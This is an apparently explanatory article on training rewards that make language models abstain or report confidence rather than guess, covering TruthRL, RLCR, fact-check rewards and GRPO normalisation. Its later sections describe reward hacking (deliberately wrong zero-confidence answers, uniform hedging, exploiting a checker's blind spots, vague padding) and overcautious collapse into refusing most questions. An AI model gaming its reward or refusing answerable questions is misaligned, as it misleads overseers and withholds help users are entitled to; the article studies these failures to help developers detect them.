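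A preference score can undo this arithmetic. Suppose raters give any answer *s* points more than a refusal, whether or not the answer is true. In the combined reward, answering then pays when

*p* > *t* − *s*(1 − *t*)/λ

With *t* = 0.75 and both *s* and λ equal to 1, the real threshold is 0.50. The model would answer questions it gets wrong nearly half the time, although the developer designed the penalty for 75% confidence. Raising λ to 5 raises the threshold to 0.70. A developer can estimate *s* by comparing the reward model's scores for answers and refusals to the same questions.

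### Who chooses the threshold, and other objections

The right value of *t* depends on who is asking and how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues accept that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical for a general benchmark, and propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. Even an arbitrary threshold then applies equally to every model, and a single model can do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated one. Some exams for humans have announced penalties this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. In a product, the company deploying the model could set *t*, since it knows more than the model's developer about the users and the harm errors would do.

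Teaching a model to follow a stated threshold has proved difficult. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put the threshold and penalty into prompts for mathematics problems. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that this kind of training did not make models behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a method that it says does.

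Another objection is that three grades are too few. A date that is one day off is penalized as heavily as an invented diagnosis, and "sometime in autumn" fits none of the grades well. Kalai and colleagues concede this but reply that three grades are still better than two. Larger penalties for more serious errors would help, but someone would have to judge how serious each error is.

It is unclear how far benchmarks have changed since 2025. In the version of their paper published in *Nature* in May 2026, Kalai and colleagues still argue, without a new count of benchmarks, that accuracy-based evaluations reward guessing. Researchers have built separate tests of abstention, such as AbstentionBench, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that additional tests can offset the incentives in the main ones.

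A developer can change how it marks internal tests without waiting for the leaderboards to change. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the cautious model in the earlier example scores 700 and the guesser scores 760 − 720 = 40. The comparison is fair only if the test instructions state the penalty, because a model told to maximise right answers is correct to guess.

### Training with three outcomes

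*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. It used GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a group contains one refusal and one wrong answer, right-or-wrong marking gives both the same reward, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either, whereas the three-way reward gives the refusal a higher score.

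They trained on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and tested on that set and three others. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Closed-book, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Closed-book, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With retrieved documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
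| With retrieved documents, two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieved documents, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward produced the highest accuracy and almost eliminated refusals. On closed-book questions, the three-way model gave 5.7 percentage points fewer right answers than the two-way model, but also 42.8 points fewer wrong ones. If the two models knew the same facts, only about 12% of the answers the three-way model withheld would have been right. That is below a 50% threshold for answering, so declining was worthwhile.

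Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and a reward of *a* for declining, answering pays above a confidence of (1 + *a*)/2. The results on CRAG, with retrieved documents, follow the order that this formula predicts:

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
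| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They judged 0 the best reward for declining, using a score of right answers minus wrong ones, which has the same weights as the reward at that setting. If the score also gave half a point for each refusal, the model in the last row would win by 51.6 to 49.2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the size of the abstention reward controls the balance, and that moderate values cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

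The main TruthRL comparison has no preference scores, so we can't tell from it whether users would like the more cautious model. It does include a version trained with standard human-feedback methods, which did worse than the starting model on closed-book questions (20.7% right, 57.8% wrong) but better than it when both had retrieved documents (42.9% right, 49.6% wrong). Preference training therefore didn't consistently raise or lower accuracy, even for a single model.

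### Paying for honest confidence

A refusal does not tell the reader how unsure the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then *p*². The model therefore gains most by giving its likeliest answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

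A model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always prevent this. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed needed paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

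| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration improved with little or no loss of accuracy. Asking the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. An error of 0.21 on the other tests is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

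*CalibraRL* (2026) combines this approach with abstention for questions answered from retrieved documents. It rewards an answer for correctness and subtracts a Brier penalty, and it bases the reward for a refusal on how often the other answers in the group were right. The reward for a wrong answer is never above −1, however low the model's confidence.

### Checking long answers against the web

A long answer contains many claims and seldom has a single reference answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) therefore used an all-or-nothing reward. A language model compared the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gave 0 if it found any contradiction and 1 if it found none. They applied this reward to models that had already completed their usual training, using requests from real conversations.

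They also measured AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model judges answers as a stand-in for human preference. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| A language model's rating of quality | 65.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
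| All-or-nothing check | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward cut the share of incorrect claims by 24 percentage points with almost no loss of preference. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Using the quality rating as the reward increased the share of incorrect claims. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

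Rewarding the share of supported claims made the model's answers less preferred, because the model learned to make vague statements and add true but irrelevant facts. Some of the difference between the two rewards may instead come from when training stopped. Chen and colleagues say they stopped training if any general test fell by more than 10%, yet this model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so the runs may not have stopped at strictly comparable points.

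On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% after training, and the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. The model had not lost factual knowledge, since its accuracy when the researchers required an answer to every question was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

This reward gives a refusal the same value as a right answer, so by the threshold formula, answering would be worthwhile only for a model that was completely certain. The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the trained model answering. In one test, a penalty weight of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers, and tripling the weight prevented this.

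### How the training algorithm can change the penalty

The threshold formula works only if a larger penalty has a larger effect on training. GRPO can remove that effect, because it usually subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model declines a question seven times and answers it once. After this calculation, the single answer scores +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9. Training then favors answering whenever the model's confidence is above 50%, even if the developer chose the penalty to set the threshold at 75%.

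The same calculation can push a model towards refusing everything. If a group contains seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal scores +2.65 no matter how slightly its reward exceeds a wrong answer's. *KARL* (2026) found that groups containing only refusals and wrong answers dominate what the model learns about abstaining. With a fixed three-way reward, the model could start refusing too often early in training and never recover. Once it refuses nearly every question, it produces few right answers for training to reinforce.

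*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) concludes that penalising errors is right for a rational agent but can be self-defeating in this kind of training. It proves the collapse for certain simplified learners and observes it in language models whose first token determines whether they answer, but it does not test freely worded refusals. TruthRL may have avoided the problem because its penalty was 1, which the calculation leaves unchanged, and because training on curated questions or retrieved documents makes a collapse less likely.

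*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to the other answers in the group. This preserved accuracy but improved abstention over the fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions.

### Signs that the reward has gone wrong

An overcautious model declines questions it used to answer correctly. Wei and colleagues found an extreme case with R-Tuning, a comparison method that teaches a model to say "I don't know" wherever its sampled answers were all wrong. On school mathematics, which was far from its training questions, a model trained this way declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% right before training. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Developers should therefore test models on easy questions from outside the training subject.

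Answers with less information can be harder to notice, so it also helps to use the earlier check for required facts and to count the correct claims in each answer. A fall in preference scores is another sign that answers have lost information, but a judge biased toward longer answers may also lower an answer's score for omitting false claims.

A model can achieve excellent calibration figures by hedging every answer equally. The RLCR model was right 62% of the time on HotpotQA. A model with the same accuracy that wrote "62% sure" beside every answer would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.24. The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better, so its confidence was only modestly more informative than a constant 62%. Developers should check whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. They should also decide how to mark an answer such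 as "possibly Leeds", because a model will learn to hedge everything if hedged errors carry no penalty.

A model may also learn to exploit the checker. The all-or-nothing reward penalised only contradictions, so a false claim could pass if no retrieved page mentioned it. Chen and colleagues checked whether claims were supported, using different language models and a stricter rule. The share of incorrect claims still fell, which suggests that this exploit did not account for the improvement. For any such reward, it is worth using a separate checker for evaluation and measuring grader error as described earlier. If scores rise steadily on the training checker but not on the separate one, the model is probably learning the training checker's weaknesses.

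The gains may not extend to questions whose answers nobody can check automatically. Chen and colleagues discarded requests for which they found fewer than three relevant pages, and the other experiments relied on reference answers. On questions about an unusual illness or a disputed historical event, the preference score may be the only reward available, so confident errors can persist while every automatic measure improves. Specialists would have to grade a sample of those answers by hand to find the errors.
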